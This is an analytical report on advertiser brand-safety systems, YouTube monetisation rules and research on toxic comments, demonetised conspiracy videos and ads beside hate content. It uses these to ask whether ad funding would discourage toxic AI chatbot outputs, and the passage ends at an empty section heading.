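# Would advertisers' brand-safety rules penalise toxic AI chatbot outputs? Evidence from YouTube and from ads in AI assistants

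## How brand safety connects content to advertising money

Brand safety means keeping ads away from content that almost no advertiser wants to appear beside, such as hate speech or graphic violence. The practice developed around websites and online video, where companies buy ad space in bulk and rarely see the pages their ads appear on. It now also matters for AI assistants because OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT, which reaches 1.2 billion people each week according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news site's version of a company announcement.

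A service that depends on advertising has a reason to keep people engaged, because more use creates more space for ads. A chatbot that provokes or shocks its users might hold their attention for longer than a polite one, but the extra use may earn little if advertisers avoid such conversations. Whether ad funding discourages provocative chatbots therefore depends on how advertisers' dislike of some content reduces revenue, and on who bears the loss. YouTube is a clear example of how this works because it publishes its rules for ads and explains how it calculates prices.

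### How an ad is sold

Many online ad slots are sold in auctions that last milliseconds. When someone opens a web page, the seller of the ad space requests bids. Advertisers use software called a "demand-side platform" to choose whether to bid, and the winner's ad loads with the page. YouTube's advertisers also buy by auction. According to the e-commerce company Shopify, they can bid a price per thousand displays of the ad (CPM, or "cost per mille") or a price per click (CPC).

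YouTube's *Understand ad revenue analytics*, a help page for creators, gives the example of a video that receives 5,000 views. Of these, 1,000 include one ad and 500 include two, which makes 2,000 ad displays. If advertisers paid $7 in total, the CPM (cost per 1,000 displays) is $3.50. If they had bid by CPC (cost per click) instead, the displays alone would have earned nothing, but ten clicks at 70 cents each would have earned the same $7.

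YouTube and the creator then split the money. YouTube pays creators 55% of net revenue from ads on a video's own page. For Shorts, its short vertical videos, it pays 45% of the revenue that it allocates to each creator by share of views. At the 55% rate, the creator in the example would receive $3.85, or 77 cents per thousand views. That is far below the CPM of $3.50, partly because YouTube keeps its share and partly because 3,500 of the 5,000 views had no ad at all. In general:

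creator's ad revenue = views × ads per view × (CPM ÷ 1,000) × creator's share

For the example, this gives 5,000 × 0.4 × 0.0035 × 0.55 = $3.85. Provocative content may raise the first term, the number of views. Advertisers' dislike of that content affects the second and third terms, the number of ads per view and the price of each ad.

### What advertisers avoid

The advertising industry distinguishes between brand safety and brand suitability. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining brand safety*, describes brand safety as a minimum standard. It excludes content unfit for any advertiser, such as a terrorist recruitment video. Brand suitability concerns an individual advertiser's narrower preferences about content that is allowed to carry ads. An airline may want to avoid a news report about a plane crash, while a soap maker may not mind it. Some large advertisers write their own rules. The British government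 assesses where its campaigns run under Government Communications' *SAFER framework for digital brand safety*, whose five principles include freedom of speech and ethics.

Both ideas depend on adjacency, meaning that an ad appears next to, before or within a piece of content. A soap commercial that plays before a video of a street fight is adjacent to that video. The boundary is less obvious in a scrolling feed, where Google applies its protections to the videos immediately before and after the ad, according to its *Mastering Media Responsibility Across AI-Powered Campaigns*.

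Advertisers and platforms needed a common vocabulary for brand safety. The American Association of Advertising Agencies published a brand-safety floor and a suitability framework in September 2018, according to Rijo. In June 2019, the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which brought together marketers, agencies, platforms and advertising technology firms. GARM published its own framework in September 2020 with eleven categories of harmful or sensitive content, and later added misinformation as a twelfth.

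For each category, GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* has a floor, below which no content should receive advertising support, and three grades of risk above it. Advertisers can choose which of these grades to accept. Two of the categories come closest to what researchers mean by toxic language:

| Level | Hate speech and acts of aggression | Obscenity and profanity |
|---|---|---|
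| Floor: no ads | Incites hatred against a group, or vilifies or dehumanises it | Excessive profanity or repulsive acts that shock, offend or insult |
| High risk | Portrays hateful or denigrating content without an educational or informational purpose | Glamorises profanity or uses it gratuitously |
| Medium risk | Dramatises hate speech in entertainment, or covers it in breaking news and opinion | Uses profanity as the genre leads people to expect, or covers it in breaking news and opinion |
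| Low risk | Treats hate speech educationally or in news features | Treats profanity educationally or in news features |

The grade depends on the treatment as much as on the subject. A rant containing a slur could fall below the floor, while a history lesson containing the same slur could be low risk. The floor is also hard to distinguish from high risk, because a classifier or reviewer has to separate content that vilifies a group from content that portrays its vilification. Harassment and bullying of individuals also fall below the floor, under a separate category for crime and harmful acts. None of the twelve categories mentions flattery or remarks meant to keep someone talking, so a chatbot could behave badly in either way without falling under any of GARM's categories.

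The framework was voluntary, and the WFA's *Inventory Tier Mapping Documents* (2023) described platforms' own settings as approximations of it. The WFA closed GARM in August 2024, according to a note added to its *GARM Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* (2022), but the categories remain in use. Google still used the industry's floor as the standard for its 2025 YouTube figures.

### How platforms, advertisers and verifiers apply the categories

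The platform first decides an item's ad eligibility, which is whether its rules allow any ad on that item. YouTube's *Advertiser-friendly content guidelines* divide videos into those that can earn ad revenue, those that may earn limited or no revenue, and those that will earn none. A news report on discrimination can earn ad revenue, a documentary that includes unobscured slurs for educational purposes may earn little or none, and a video that disparages a protected group will earn none.

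Demonetisation is a platform's decision to show few or no ads on a video or channel that stays online. For example, street-fight footage can lose its ads and still collect views. Automated systems first check a video during upload, usually in under 20 minutes, and creators can ask for a human review. A yellow icon marks the middle level. YouTube says this icon means that brands can opt out of the video, so it may earn less.

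These rules change over time, so a video's earnings can change even if its language doesn't. In November 2022, YouTube warned that videos with profanity in the first seven seconds might earn no ad revenue. It softened the penalty to limited revenue in March 2023, and since July 2025 even videos with strong profanity in those seconds can earn ad revenue, as YouTube's *Upcoming and recent ad guideline updates* show.

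Advertisers then make choices of their own within the eligible supply. Google's *About content exclusions for Video campaigns* sets out three inventory types:

- Expanded inventory covers every video that meets YouTube's standards for ads, including comedy and documentaries with strong profanity throughout.
- Standard inventory, the default, leaves out that strong profanity but keeps moderate profanity in comic or artistic work.
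- Limited inventory drops the moderate profanity as well, and with it some of YouTube's most popular music videos.

Advertisers can also exclude topics, keywords or particular channels. Keywords are imprecise, so a brand that blocks the word "death" may keep its ads off film reviews and video games as well as reports of killings, a problem AdExchanger described in its coverage of a DoubleVerify product.

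Advertisers pay outside verifiers such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) to check where their ads run. On the open web, these firms scan pages in advance, because an ad auction leaves no time to read them, and give each page a category and usually a risk level. Advertisers can use these ratings before or after they buy ad space.

In pre-bid filtering, the demand-side platform looks up a page's score and does not bid if the page breaks the advertiser's settings. A page that no verifier has scanned has no score, so Google's buying tool also lets advertisers block unrated pages. In post-bid verification, code inspects the ad's surroundings just before the ad appears. McLaughlin, then DoubleVerify's chief operating officer, explained in 2020 that the advertiser can block the ad at that point or let it run and receive a report. His company leaves all of these settings off until a client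 turns them on.

Post-bid code blocks an ad after the advertiser has already bought the space, and DoubleVerify acknowledges in a press release on TVNews4U that the advertiser still bears the cost. The brand avoids embarrassment, but the seller of the space can still collect the money. The content loses revenue only if advertisers refuse to bid or later stop buying from that seller.

### Three ways that dislike can reach revenue

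The most direct loss occurs when no ad runs on the item. In the formula above, ads per view fall to zero, so extra views add nothing to ad revenue. Eligibility rules cause this loss without any individual advertiser having to make a decision. But a missing ad is weak evidence of a penalty, because YouTube lists several other reasons an ad might not appear, including that the viewer has a Premium subscription or that no ads are aimed at that viewer.

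In the second channel, the ad still runs but sells for less. Suppose four advertisers would pay $8, $7, $5 and $3 per thousand displays on an ordinary video. If the two highest bidders exclude videos with heavy profanity, the best remaining offer on such a video is $5. YouTube's yellow icon can have both effects, since the video may attract fewer ads and fewer bidders.

According to Google, advertisers who choose the limited inventory can pay a CPM more than 35% higher than those on the standard setting, and excluding over 1,000 keywords can add more than 20%. This is probably because strict advertisers compete for a smaller supply of mild videos. These premiums do not show how much less the avoided videos earn. Google also has an interest in stressing the cost of caution, because it sells the ad space and uses these figures to encourage looser settings. A low CPM on a single video is not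 clear evidence of a brand-safety penalty either, because prices also vary with the season, the viewer's country and the ad format.

The third channel is advertisers' withdrawal from the whole platform. In 2017, after The Times of London found large brands' ads beside extremist videos on YouTube, more than 250 advertisers suspended spending, by the newspaper's count. Such a withdrawal removes their bids from every video, so a cooking video can earn less because of an extremist one. The platform therefore has a reason to act even when the offending video earned almost nothing. Later that year, YouTube widened its ad rules on hateful content and cited demands from advertisers and creators.

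### What must hold for the pressure to change content

These losses can change what people or machines produce only if someone first detects the toxic item. According to Google's internal data, YouTube's brand-safety effectiveness was 99%, measured against the industry's floor. But according to Forrester's *The Curtain Falls On GARM*, researchers found in 2024 that many WFA member brands were still buying ad space below GARM's floor, despite using technology from accredited verifiers.

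Chatbots make detection harder still because an assistant writes its answer in real time, so nobody can classify it in advance as they would a video or an article (Gentzel, *The AI Chat Ad Frontier*). Gentzel's employer, Channel Factory, sells services in this field, but the technical point is sound. This is a bigger problem for outside verifiers than for the company running the assistant, which can check a finished answer before placing an ad under it. Until recently, ChatGPT's advertisers relied mainly on OpenAI's own rules, which keep ads out of hateful, profane and emotionally vulnerable conversations. IAS began checking placements for selected advertisers in October 2026, but it has not disclosed its method (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*).

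The loss must also exceed what the toxicity brings in. If provocation doubles a video's views, the creator still earns more from ads unless fewer ads or lower CPMs cut ad revenue per view by at least half. Income from other sources raises that threshold, because a devoted audience can earn a creator money even when advertisers avoid the videos. YouTube pays creators 70% of net revenue from channel memberships and viewers' paid messages, and it divides its pool of Premium subscription money according to watch time and views.

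Finally, the loss has to fall on whoever decides what is produced. A YouTube creator who loses ads has a clear reason to change the next video. Someone who leaves an abusive comment under a video has no ad revenue to lose, although the creator or the platform might respond by moderating comments. The link seems more direct in an AI assistant, because a company such as OpenAI both trains the model and sells the ads. But the user writes part of every conversation. If a user makes a hateful request, OpenAI may lose an ad even if the reply is civil, and that loss gives the company no reason to change how its model answers.

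## The YouTube study of toxic comments, engagement and monetisation

Some YouTube creators court controversy because an angry audience still watches. *Clout Chasing for the Sake of Content Monetization* (Bertaglia, Dubois and Goanta, 2021) discussed how creators turn this kind of attention into money. *The Monetisation of Toxicity* (Bertaglia, Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2024) analysed data and found that videos with more toxic comments had more comments in total but fewer signs that the creator was earning from the video.

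The researchers scored the toxicity of commenters' language and counted links and keywords in video descriptions. They did not measure how toxic the videos were or how much the ads earned. The apparent finding that toxicity increases engagement but reduces revenue therefore offers only limited support for the hope that advertisers will keep chatbots civil.

### How the researchers built their data

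Bertaglia and colleagues used Reddit discussions to pick 20 controversial YouTube channels. They collected 16,349 videos and about 105.9 million comments, roughly 6,500 per video. The video counts in their table of channels add up to 17,355, about 6% more than their stated total, so averages calculated from that table are approximate.

The researchers searched each video's description for monetisation cues, which are links or keywords suggesting that the creator earns from sponsors, affiliates, merchandise or donations. An affiliate link, for example, pays the creator a commission when a viewer follows it and buys something. A description with an affiliate link and a link to the creator's T-shirt shop would contain two cues.

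The researchers scored the comments with a ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise. They trained it on ALYT, a dataset from *Abusive Language on Social Media Through the Legal Looking Glass* (Bertaglia, Grigoriu and colleagues, 2021). ALYT contains 20,215 comments on videos about gender identity, veganism and workplace diversity. Six law students rated the comments from 1 (clearly not abusive) to 7 (clearly abusive), based on whether a comment incited hatred against a group, distressed its target or degraded someone in public opinion. About 11% of the comments counted as abusive.

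All six students rated a test set of 300 comments, but only one student rated each of the other comments. At least four of the six chose the same point on the scale for 64% of the test set. When the scale was reduced to three classes (abusive, not abusive and in between), at least four chose the same class for 92%. The students therefore mostly agreed on whether a comment was abusive, but agreed less on how abusive it was.

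The trained model had an R² of 0.381, meaning it accounted for about 38% of the variation in the human ratings, so it is a rough guide to the toxicity of any single comment. Random errors matter less across thousands of comments, but errors that recur throughout a channel do not cancel out. If one channel's fans insult each other as a running joke, the model may overrate the toxicity of the comments on every video on that channel.

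Each video's toxicity score is the median of its comments' scores plus their interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). If a quarter of a video's comments score below 0.15, half below 0.20 and three-quarters below 0.30, the median is 0.20 and the interquartile range is 0.15, so the video scores 0.35. A video whose comments all score close to 0.30 would score only about 0.30, even though its typical comment is more toxic.

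This formula also gives little weight to the worst comments, which would probably worry an advertiser most. If one comment in ten is abusive, which is close to the rate in ALYT, the abusive comments will normally lie above the 75th percentile, so they could become much more toxic without changing the video's score.

### What the regressions show

Bertaglia and colleagues compared each video's toxicity score with its engagement (views, comments and likes) and its number of monetisation cues. They used logarithms for the engagement measures, which stops a few hit videos from dominating the results. The last column below uses their coefficients to show the change associated with a one-standard-deviation (0.0425) increase in toxicity, assuming that toxicity scores run from 0 to 1 and that the logarithms are natural.

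| Outcome | Coefficient on comment toxicity | With one standard deviation more toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Views (log) | −0.36, not statistically significant | About 1.5% fewer |
| Comments (log) | +3.11 | About 14% more |
| Likes (log) | −2.60 | About 10% fewer |
| Monetisation cues | −8.71 | 0.37 fewer per video |

The coefficients look large because each describes a jump from 0 to 1 on the toxicity scale, far more than the usual gap between two videos. A 0.0425 increase in toxicity corresponds to e^(3.11 × 0.0425) ≈ 1.14 times as many comments, or 14% more. For cues, the change is −8.71 × 0.0425 ≈ −0.37 per video, a drop of about a sixth from the average of about 2.2. Over 100 videos, a creator would post around 183 cues instead of 220.

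These are average tendencies, and individual videos vary widely around them. Calculations from the published tables suggest that toxicity explains about 0.6% of the variation in log comments and about 4% in cues. The toxicity of a video's comments would therefore hardly help predict how many links its creator had posted.

Of the three engagement measures, only the number of comments rises with toxicity. Likes fall, and views show no clear change. The summary in *The Monetisation of Toxicity*, that toxic comments correlate with higher engagement, therefore holds only for the first measure. The link between toxicity and the number of comments is not very surprising, since people quarrel in a comment section by posting comments.

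Extra comments also bring in no ad revenue by themselves. An argument under a video leads to more ad displays only if it brings viewers back to watch again. So the study offers little evidence for the first half of the supposed split, that toxicity brings in attention a platform could sell.

### Comment toxicity and content toxicity

A video and its comments can differ sharply in tone. Alshamrani, Abusnaina and colleagues (2021), in *Hate, Obscenity, and Insults*, found that 11% of the comments on children's videos were toxic, about the same as the abusive share in ALYT, although the two teams used different definitions. A cheerful cartoon or a calm video by someone whom other users are harassing can attract abuse, while a hateful video may have friendly comments if its audience agrees with it.

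Toxicity in videos and toxicity in comments can also follow different patterns. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms for YouTube* (2025) describes a study that followed chains of recommendations from one video to the next and scored videos and comments separately. Among the more toxic long videos, video toxicity increased along the chain, while comment toxicity started high and stayed high.

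YouTube's ad rules apply to the creator's material. According to YouTube's *Best practices for creating advertiser friendly content*, the company considers the video, title, thumbnail, description and tags. Comments are not on the list, so a creator whose viewers swear at one another should keep full ad eligibility if the creator's own material follows the rules.

There has been at least one exception. In February 2019, advertisers pulled their spending after a YouTuber drew attention to predatory comments on videos of children. Gizmodo quoted a warning from YouTube that, even on a suitable video, "inappropriate comments could result in your video receiving limited or no ads". Gizmodo also reported that YouTube limited ads on some videos that might put minors at risk and turned off comments on millions of videos of minors. Comments can therefore lead to a creator losing ads, but this case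 involved the sexual exploitation of children and a public advertiser boycott, so it provides little evidence about whether ordinary insults would have the same effect.

Comment toxicity might still be a useful proxy for video toxicity if hostile videos usually attract hostile comments. Bertaglia and colleagues did not score the videos, so their data cannot show how good a proxy it is. In an AI assistant, the closest counterpart to a YouTube comment is the user's message, so a finding about abusive commenters is more relevant to abusive users than to abusive chatbots.

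### Monetisation cues and ad revenue

The measure of money is just as indirect. YouTube can place ads on a video that has no links in its description, so a video with no cues may still earn well. A video with six cues may earn nothing from ads if YouTube has demonetised it. A creator can also thank a sponsor aloud in the video without mentioning it in the description. Finally, the number of cues doesn't show how much a creator earns, since one sponsor may pay more than a dozen affiliate links bring in.

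Ad revenue and cues may even move in opposite directions. Sun, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Trust to Transactions*, cite earlier research suggesting that YouTube's changing ad rules and unpredictable demonetisation push creators towards steadier income, such as affiliate marketing. If YouTube removed the ads from a channel and the creator added two affiliate links to every description in response, the channel's ad revenue would fall to zero while its cue count rose. If this were common, advertisers' dislike of a channel would show up as more cues, the opposite of what Bertaglia and colleagues found.

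The cues also differ in how much they depend on a brand's approval. A sponsor can refuse to work with a creator whose audience posts toxic comments, which would closely resemble a brand-safety penalty. But creators can sell their own merchandise or ask for donations without any advertiser's consent. The coefficient of −8.71 covers all the cues together, so it could reflect fewer merchandise links as well as fewer sponsors.

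Counting cues by matching lists of web addresses and keywords is also prone to error. Sun and colleagues tested several ways of finding affiliate links in a study of two million YouTube videos. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged links that are affiliate links with the share of all affiliate links that the method finds. Older methods based on patterns in web addresses scored between 18.5% and 23.1%, largely because many creators use shortened links that hide their destination. A method that clicked each link and tracked where it led scored at least 92.8%.

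Keywords worked better for finding the sentences in which creators disclose that they earn from a link. A keyword detector based partly on work by Bertaglia and colleagues scored 86.4%, against 96.8% for a trained language classifier. Neither test used the exact lists from the 2024 study, so that study's error rate is unknown. If its lists missed links at random, the count would mainly be noisier. It would be more serious if some channels habitually used shortened links, because those channels would seem to monetise less than they do.

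Other evidence shows that creators can earn a lot while attracting hostile comments. Winta Zesu, who makes videos intended to anger people, told Marketplace's *How content creators profit from rage baiting* (2024) that hate comments drive her revenue. She estimated that she had made $150,000 in a year and said that TikTok, Instagram and YouTube paid her. One successful creator's case doesn't establish what usually happens, and the figure is her own estimate. But her case includes direct payments from platforms, which the cue count leaves out.

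### Differences between channels

The 20 channels differ greatly in how many links their creators post. Yumi King's channel has a low toxicity score of 26.0 on a 100-point scale and about 6.5 cues per video, while lil lunchbox has a high score of 41.6 and about 0.1 cues per video. Bertaglia and colleagues also note that some creators monetise extensively despite high toxicity, and conclude only that controversy "does not necessarily lead to financial gain".

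Contrasts like this can produce a negative coefficient even if toxicity has no effect on any creator. If Yumi King pasted the same block of links under every video, however viewers behaved, and lil lunchbox almost never posted links, toxicity and cues would be unrelated within each channel. But a line between the two channels' averages would still fall by 6.4 cues over 0.156 points of toxicity, or about 41 cues per unit. A regression that pools all the videos cannot separate this kind of difference from a real response to toxicity.

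The pooled slope is in fact a weighted average of two others:

pooled slope = s × slope between channels + (1 − s) × slope within channels

Here s is the share of the variation in toxicity that lies between channels. A line fitted through the 20 channel averages falls by about 29 cues per unit of toxicity. If s were 0.3, differences between channels alone would produce a pooled coefficient of 0.3 × −29 = −8.7, which matches the published one, even if toxicity and cues were unrelated within every channel. The match is only illustrative, because the true value of s is unknown and the slope of −29 counts every channel equally, whereas the pooled regression gives more weight to channels with many videos.

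The line through the averages also depends heavily on two channels. Without Yumi King and Life Plus Cindy, its slope flattens from about −29 to about −11. Although the sample has 16,349 videos, a comparison between creators has only 20 cases.

A channel's subject and size could affect how many monetisation cues it has, even if no advertiser reacts to toxicity. A creator who reviews make-up has many products to link to and may attract politer comments than one who covers feuds between YouTubers. Sun and colleagues found that affiliate links were especially common in product-oriented communities and among larger creators.

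Moderation could even reverse the direction of cause and effect. Creators with sponsors have a reason to delete abusive comments, and researchers who collect comments later see only those left up, so monetisation might lower the toxicity they observe. Moderation may have a large effect. YouTube's *An update to our harassment policy* reports that early adopters of a tool for reviewing doubtful comments before they appear saw 75% fewer user flags on comments.

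The choice of channels could itself create a link between how commercial a channel is and how vicious its audience is. Reddit users may call a channel controversial because it is blatantly commercial or because its audience is vicious, and they are less likely to discuss one with neither trait. Among the channels they discuss, the less commercial ones will then tend to have more vicious audiences, even if the two traits are unrelated across YouTube as a whole. The sample also has no ordinary channels for comparison, so it cannot show whether controversial creators earn less than uncontroversial ones.

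### What a within-channel comparison would show

A better test would compare each channel's videos with one another. In its simplest form, the regression would be:

cues on a video = channel's usual level + b × comment toxicity + other factors + error

The first term gives every channel its own baseline, so Yumi King's many links and lil lunchbox's few would no longer affect b. Instead, b would show whether a creator's videos with unusually toxic comments have fewer cues than the same creator's other videos. The other factors should include upload date, because a growing channel may gain both sponsors and hostile viewers.

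This kind of control can change a result substantially, as Lee and Kim (2026) found when studying a different question in *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments*. They used 2,920 videos from 160 political channels around the US presidential debate of September 2024 to examine whether toxic video titles attract "partisan warriors", people who go to the other side's channels to post abuse.

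In the model without a baseline for each channel, toxic titles seemed to deter such commenters on liberal channels (coefficient −1.10) but not on conservative ones. When Lee and Kim added the baselines, the coefficient shrank to −0.29 and the difference between liberal and conservative channels was no longer statistically significant. Most of the apparent effect had come from which channels these people commented on.

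No one appears to have rerun Bertaglia and colleagues' regression in this way, so it is unclear whether the −8.71 would shrink to zero or a smaller negative relationship would remain, as it did for Lee and Kim.

Even then, timing would complicate the interpretation, because creators usually write a description when they upload a video, before anyone has commented on it. The comments can hardly explain links that were already there, unless the creator edits the description later. If toxicity drives sponsors away, the effect should appear on later videos. Researchers could test this by comparing the toxicity of a channel's comments in one month with the number of new sponsor links in the following months.

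A study of that kind could show whether creators lose sponsors because their audiences are hostile. It would not cover the ads that YouTube itself sells. To study those, researchers have to record which videos carry ads.

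## Which YouTube videos carry ads

YouTube doesn't publish a list of the videos it has demonetised, so outside researchers have to visit videos and note which ones show ads. Ballard, Smothers and colleagues (2022) did this on a large scale between June and October 2021 for *Conspiracy Brokers*. They found far fewer ads on conspiracy videos than on mainstream ones, and the ads on conspiracy videos were more often for dubious products.

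This evidence reflects ad revenue more directly than monetisation cues do, because it covers the ads that YouTube itself places. But conspiracy videos are not necessarily toxic. The sample could include a calm lecture arguing that the Earth is flat, and Ballard and colleagues did not set out to study hateful or extremist videos.

### Testing for demonetisation with repeated visits

Ballard and colleagues collected 93,449 conspiracy videos from 818 channels that earlier researchers had labelled. For comparison, they collected 47,847 mainstream videos using software that started at YouTube's home page and followed recommendations. They turned off personalised ads so that the choice of ad depended on the video, the approximate location and the time of day. The software recorded at most one ad per visit.

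A single visit without an ad means little, because YouTube doesn't show an ad on every view. Several visits without one mean more. If an ad appears on a share p of visits, and the visits are independent, then:

chance of seeing no ad in n visits = (1 − p)ⁿ

For a video that shows an ad on 20% of visits, this chance is about 9% after 11 visits and 0.1% after 30.

The software visited each conspiracy video 11 times on average and found no ads on 82% of them. Of the mainstream videos it visited more than ten times, only 29% had no ads. Among videos with at least one recorded ad, which could clearly carry ads, conspiracy videos showed one on about 20% of visits, compared with almost 50% for mainstream videos.

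The totals for all the conspiracy videos work out to an ad on about 4% of visits. The paper's summary gives the conspiracy rate as 16% of the mainstream rate, but that figure matches the number of ads recorded per video, without adjusting for the number of visits. If ads per view fell from 0.5 to 0.04 and ad prices stayed the same, a video would need about twelve times as many views to earn the same from ads.

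The researchers saw no ads on 348 conspiracy channels and at least one on 467 others, after an average of 1,059 visits per channel. Chance cannot plausibly explain the absence of ads over so many visits. Of the channels with ads, 182 also had videos that showed none after 30 or more visits. YouTube therefore probably demonetises both individual videos and entire channels.

### Why a missing ad does not prove demonetisation

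Ballard and colleagues could not tell whether YouTube had barred ads from a video, advertisers had declined to bid, or the creator had turned ads off. The last possibility is realistic because YouTube advises creators to turn off ads on videos that break its ad rules.

Repeated visits are also less reliable for videos that rarely show ads. If an ad appears on 5% of visits, the chance of seeing none in 11 visits is 57%. A video with limited ads could therefore easily look like one with no ads.

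Part of the gap in ads between mainstream and conspiracy videos may also reflect audience size, since the mainstream videos averaged millions of views. Conspiracy videos with ads averaged 42,776 views, while those without averaged 11,811. Ballard and colleagues suggest that YouTube may recommend videos more often when it can sell ads on them, but small channels' exclusion from YouTube's Partner Program could produce the same pattern. At the time, a channel needed more than 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous year to earn a share of ad revenue through the programme.

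An ad on a video doesn't prove that the creator earned anything, because YouTube can place ads on videos by creators outside its Partner Programme and keep all the revenue.

### Which advertisers remained

Many ordinary companies still advertised on conspiracy videos. About 1,400 advertisers appeared on both conspiracy and mainstream videos, and they accounted for 77% of the ads on conspiracy videos. Amazon's pharmacy was one of the two most frequent. Ballard and colleagues found similar levels of ads from well-known brands on both kinds of video, although major retailers accounted for 3.7% of ads on conspiracy videos and 8.9% on mainstream ones.

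The groups differed much more in predatory or deceptive ads, which made up 15% of ads on conspiracy videos and 1.4% on mainstream ones. Ads for courses promising easy money were the most common kind. Others were for supplements that supposedly cured type 2 diabetes or underwear that supposedly blocked 5G signals.

These percentages are shares of the ads shown, and conspiracy videos showed few ads. At the rough rates above, 100 visits spread across all the conspiracy videos would produce about 0.6 predatory ads, close to the 0.7 for mainstream videos. But 100 visits to the minority of conspiracy videos that still carried ads would produce about three, so the extra exposure to predatory ads was concentrated on those videos.

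The predatory advertisers may have chosen these videos, or Google's system may have placed their ads there because it predicted more clicks. Low bidders may also have won ad space that others did not want. In each case, some buyers remain after cautious brands leave. Ballard and colleagues could not see ad prices, so it is unclear how much of the lost revenue these buyers replace.

### How YouTube decides whether a video can carry ads

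When creators upload a video and turn on ads, they first fill in a questionnaire about its content, which YouTube calls self-certification. YouTube compares these answers with its own decisions and can usually judge a creator's accuracy after 20 videos. Repeated and serious errors can lead YouTube to review the channel's place in the Partner Program.

According to YouTube's *Uploading videos to monetize with ads*, creators with a record of rating their own videos accurately can publish a video with ads immediately. Automated checks may still overturn their rating, usually within an hour. For new or less accurate creators, YouTube relies more on its automated systems and shows no ads until the checks have finished.

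Since March 2025, some videos have gone through an additional review, possibly by a person, and a decision can take up to 24 hours. A video that fails the checks gets a notice of limited or no ad earnings. The creator can appeal once, according to YouTube's *Submit an appeal for videos with "Limited ad earnings"*. A reviewer then watches the video and checks its title and other details, which can take up to seven days. The reviewer's decision is final.

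Creators can also learn from appeals what to leave out of future videos, such as an insult that lost them ads. YouTube shows them where their rating differed from the reviewer's, and sometimes marks the moments in the video that broke the rules.

People outside YouTube see much less of this process. Dunna, Keith and colleagues (2022) examined the demonetisation algorithms in *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain* and described automated ad decisions as a source of tension between YouTube and creators.

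YouTube's guidelines draw the following distinctions for abusive, misleading and distressing content:

| Subject | Can earn ad revenue | May earn limited or no ad revenue | Will earn none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | Frequent moderate profanity in the video | Profanity in most sentences, or moderate profanity in the title | Strong profanity in the title |
| Attacks on people | Criticism of someone's opinions or actions without demeaning intent | Educational use of footage in which someone abuses another person | Malicious insults or harassment |
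| Conspiracy claims | Documentaries that debunk harmful misinformation | Educational use of footage in which someone denies a tragedy | Denial that a tragedy happened, or promotion of anti-vaccine claims |
| Distressing subjects | Non-graphic drama about suicide or domestic abuse | A story of recovery from bulimia | Graphic depictions of self-harm |

The penalty therefore depends only partly on toxicity. A gentle account of recovering from bulimia may lose ads, while a video full of moderate swearing can keep them. The rules could lead a creator to stop discussing bulimia but keep swearing, which would change the content without making it more civil.

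### Changes in the rules

YouTube has eased its ad rules several times, including its profanity rules in July 2025. In September 2023, it relaxed its rules on what it calls "controversial issues", allowing full ad revenue for non-graphic discussion of subjects such as abortion and adult sexual abuse. YouTube acknowledged that some groups of creators felt they received more yellow icons because these subjects affected them more than others.

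In January 2026, YouTube extended full ad eligibility to non-graphic dramatisations of such issues. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), the change also covered domestic abuse, self-harm, suicide and sexual harassment, while restrictions remained on child abuse, child sex trafficking and eating disorders. YouTube said it wanted creators to earn ad revenue from these stories "while respecting advertiser choice and industry sentiment", as The Republic reported. This explanation implies that advertisers' attitudes can change.

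Some rules have become stricter. In December 2024, YouTube restricted ads on videos that promote sexually explicit synthetic content or explain how to make it. But its updates on misinformation clarified existing rules. One, announced for November 2021, a month after Ballard and colleagues finished collecting data, gave clearer guidance that videos promoting climate change denial may not run ads. Another, in October 2023, specified that videos making false claims that could undermine elections earn no ad revenue. YouTube said its enforcement had not changed.

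YouTube's recent rule changes mostly make it easier to earn money from videos that contain swearing or cover painful subjects. Its list of updates since 2019 includes no comparable relaxation for hate or harassment. If YouTube enforces its rules, hateful videos are therefore more likely to be penalised than crude ones.

### Ads beside hateful content

CyberWell, a non-profit group that campaigns against antisemitism online, found ads on 24% of the antisemitic English-language videos it examined and 36% of the Arabic ones. The group used AI to flag hundreds of videos posted between October 2023 and 2024, according to JNS's *Antisemitism on YouTube led to monetizing hate content, report finds*. Its analysts check each post against the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism.

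CyberWell selected these videos because it considered them antisemitic, so the percentages do not measure how much of YouTube's advertising appears beside hate. CyberWell judged that most of the videos broke YouTube's rules, but its definition of antisemitism differs from those rules, and some of the videos may have carried ads legitimately. The group has an interest in drawing attention to failures, although that does not make its count wrong.

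CyberWell found no ads on about three-quarters of the English videos. YouTube may have demonetised many of them, but some could have come from channels too small to earn ad revenue. CyberWell says creators avoided YouTube's checks, which depend heavily on voice recognition, by putting antisemitic messages in on-screen text or images.

YouTube also showed ads in search results for hate groups. In the summer of 2023, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) and the Tech Transparency Project searched for 130 antisemitic and white supremacist groups and movements. Ads appeared in YouTube's results for 67 of the names, compared with 40 on X, four on Instagram and one on Facebook. A search for one white supremacist prison gang returned an ad for the furniture retailer Wayfair.

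The Wayfair ad appeared in search results, which is different from running on a hateful video. The video below it was about a whites-only colony funded by drug sales and could have been ordinary reporting. Still, ADL could find no brand-safety rule in YouTube's policies for ads in search results, so rules written for videos may leave other ad space unprotected.

The two organisations also found ads on the music of white supremacist bands. A Microsoft ad played before a song by White American Youth, and a McDonald's ad played on YouTube Music before a song that opened with Nazi chants. YouTube's software had generated these videos automatically from recordings and album covers. ADL did not estimate how common such ads were, and it is unclear whether the bands received any of the ad revenue.

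Journalists at The Markup tested an earlier stage of the process, in which advertisers search for videos and channels to advertise on. *Google Has a Secret Blocklist that Hides YouTube Hate Videos from Advertisers* (2021) reported that Google blocked some of 86 hate-related search terms but missed dozens of others. A second article, *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021), found that advertisers could search for "White lives matter" but not "Black Lives Matter".

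Google replied that other safeguards had kept all ads off the hateful content, according to Business Insider. The Markup's test showed what advertisers could search for, not where their ads appeared, so it cannot confirm or refute Google's claim. The test does show that a crude filter can miss hateful material while making it harder to fund videos that oppose racism.

### Income that YouTube does not control

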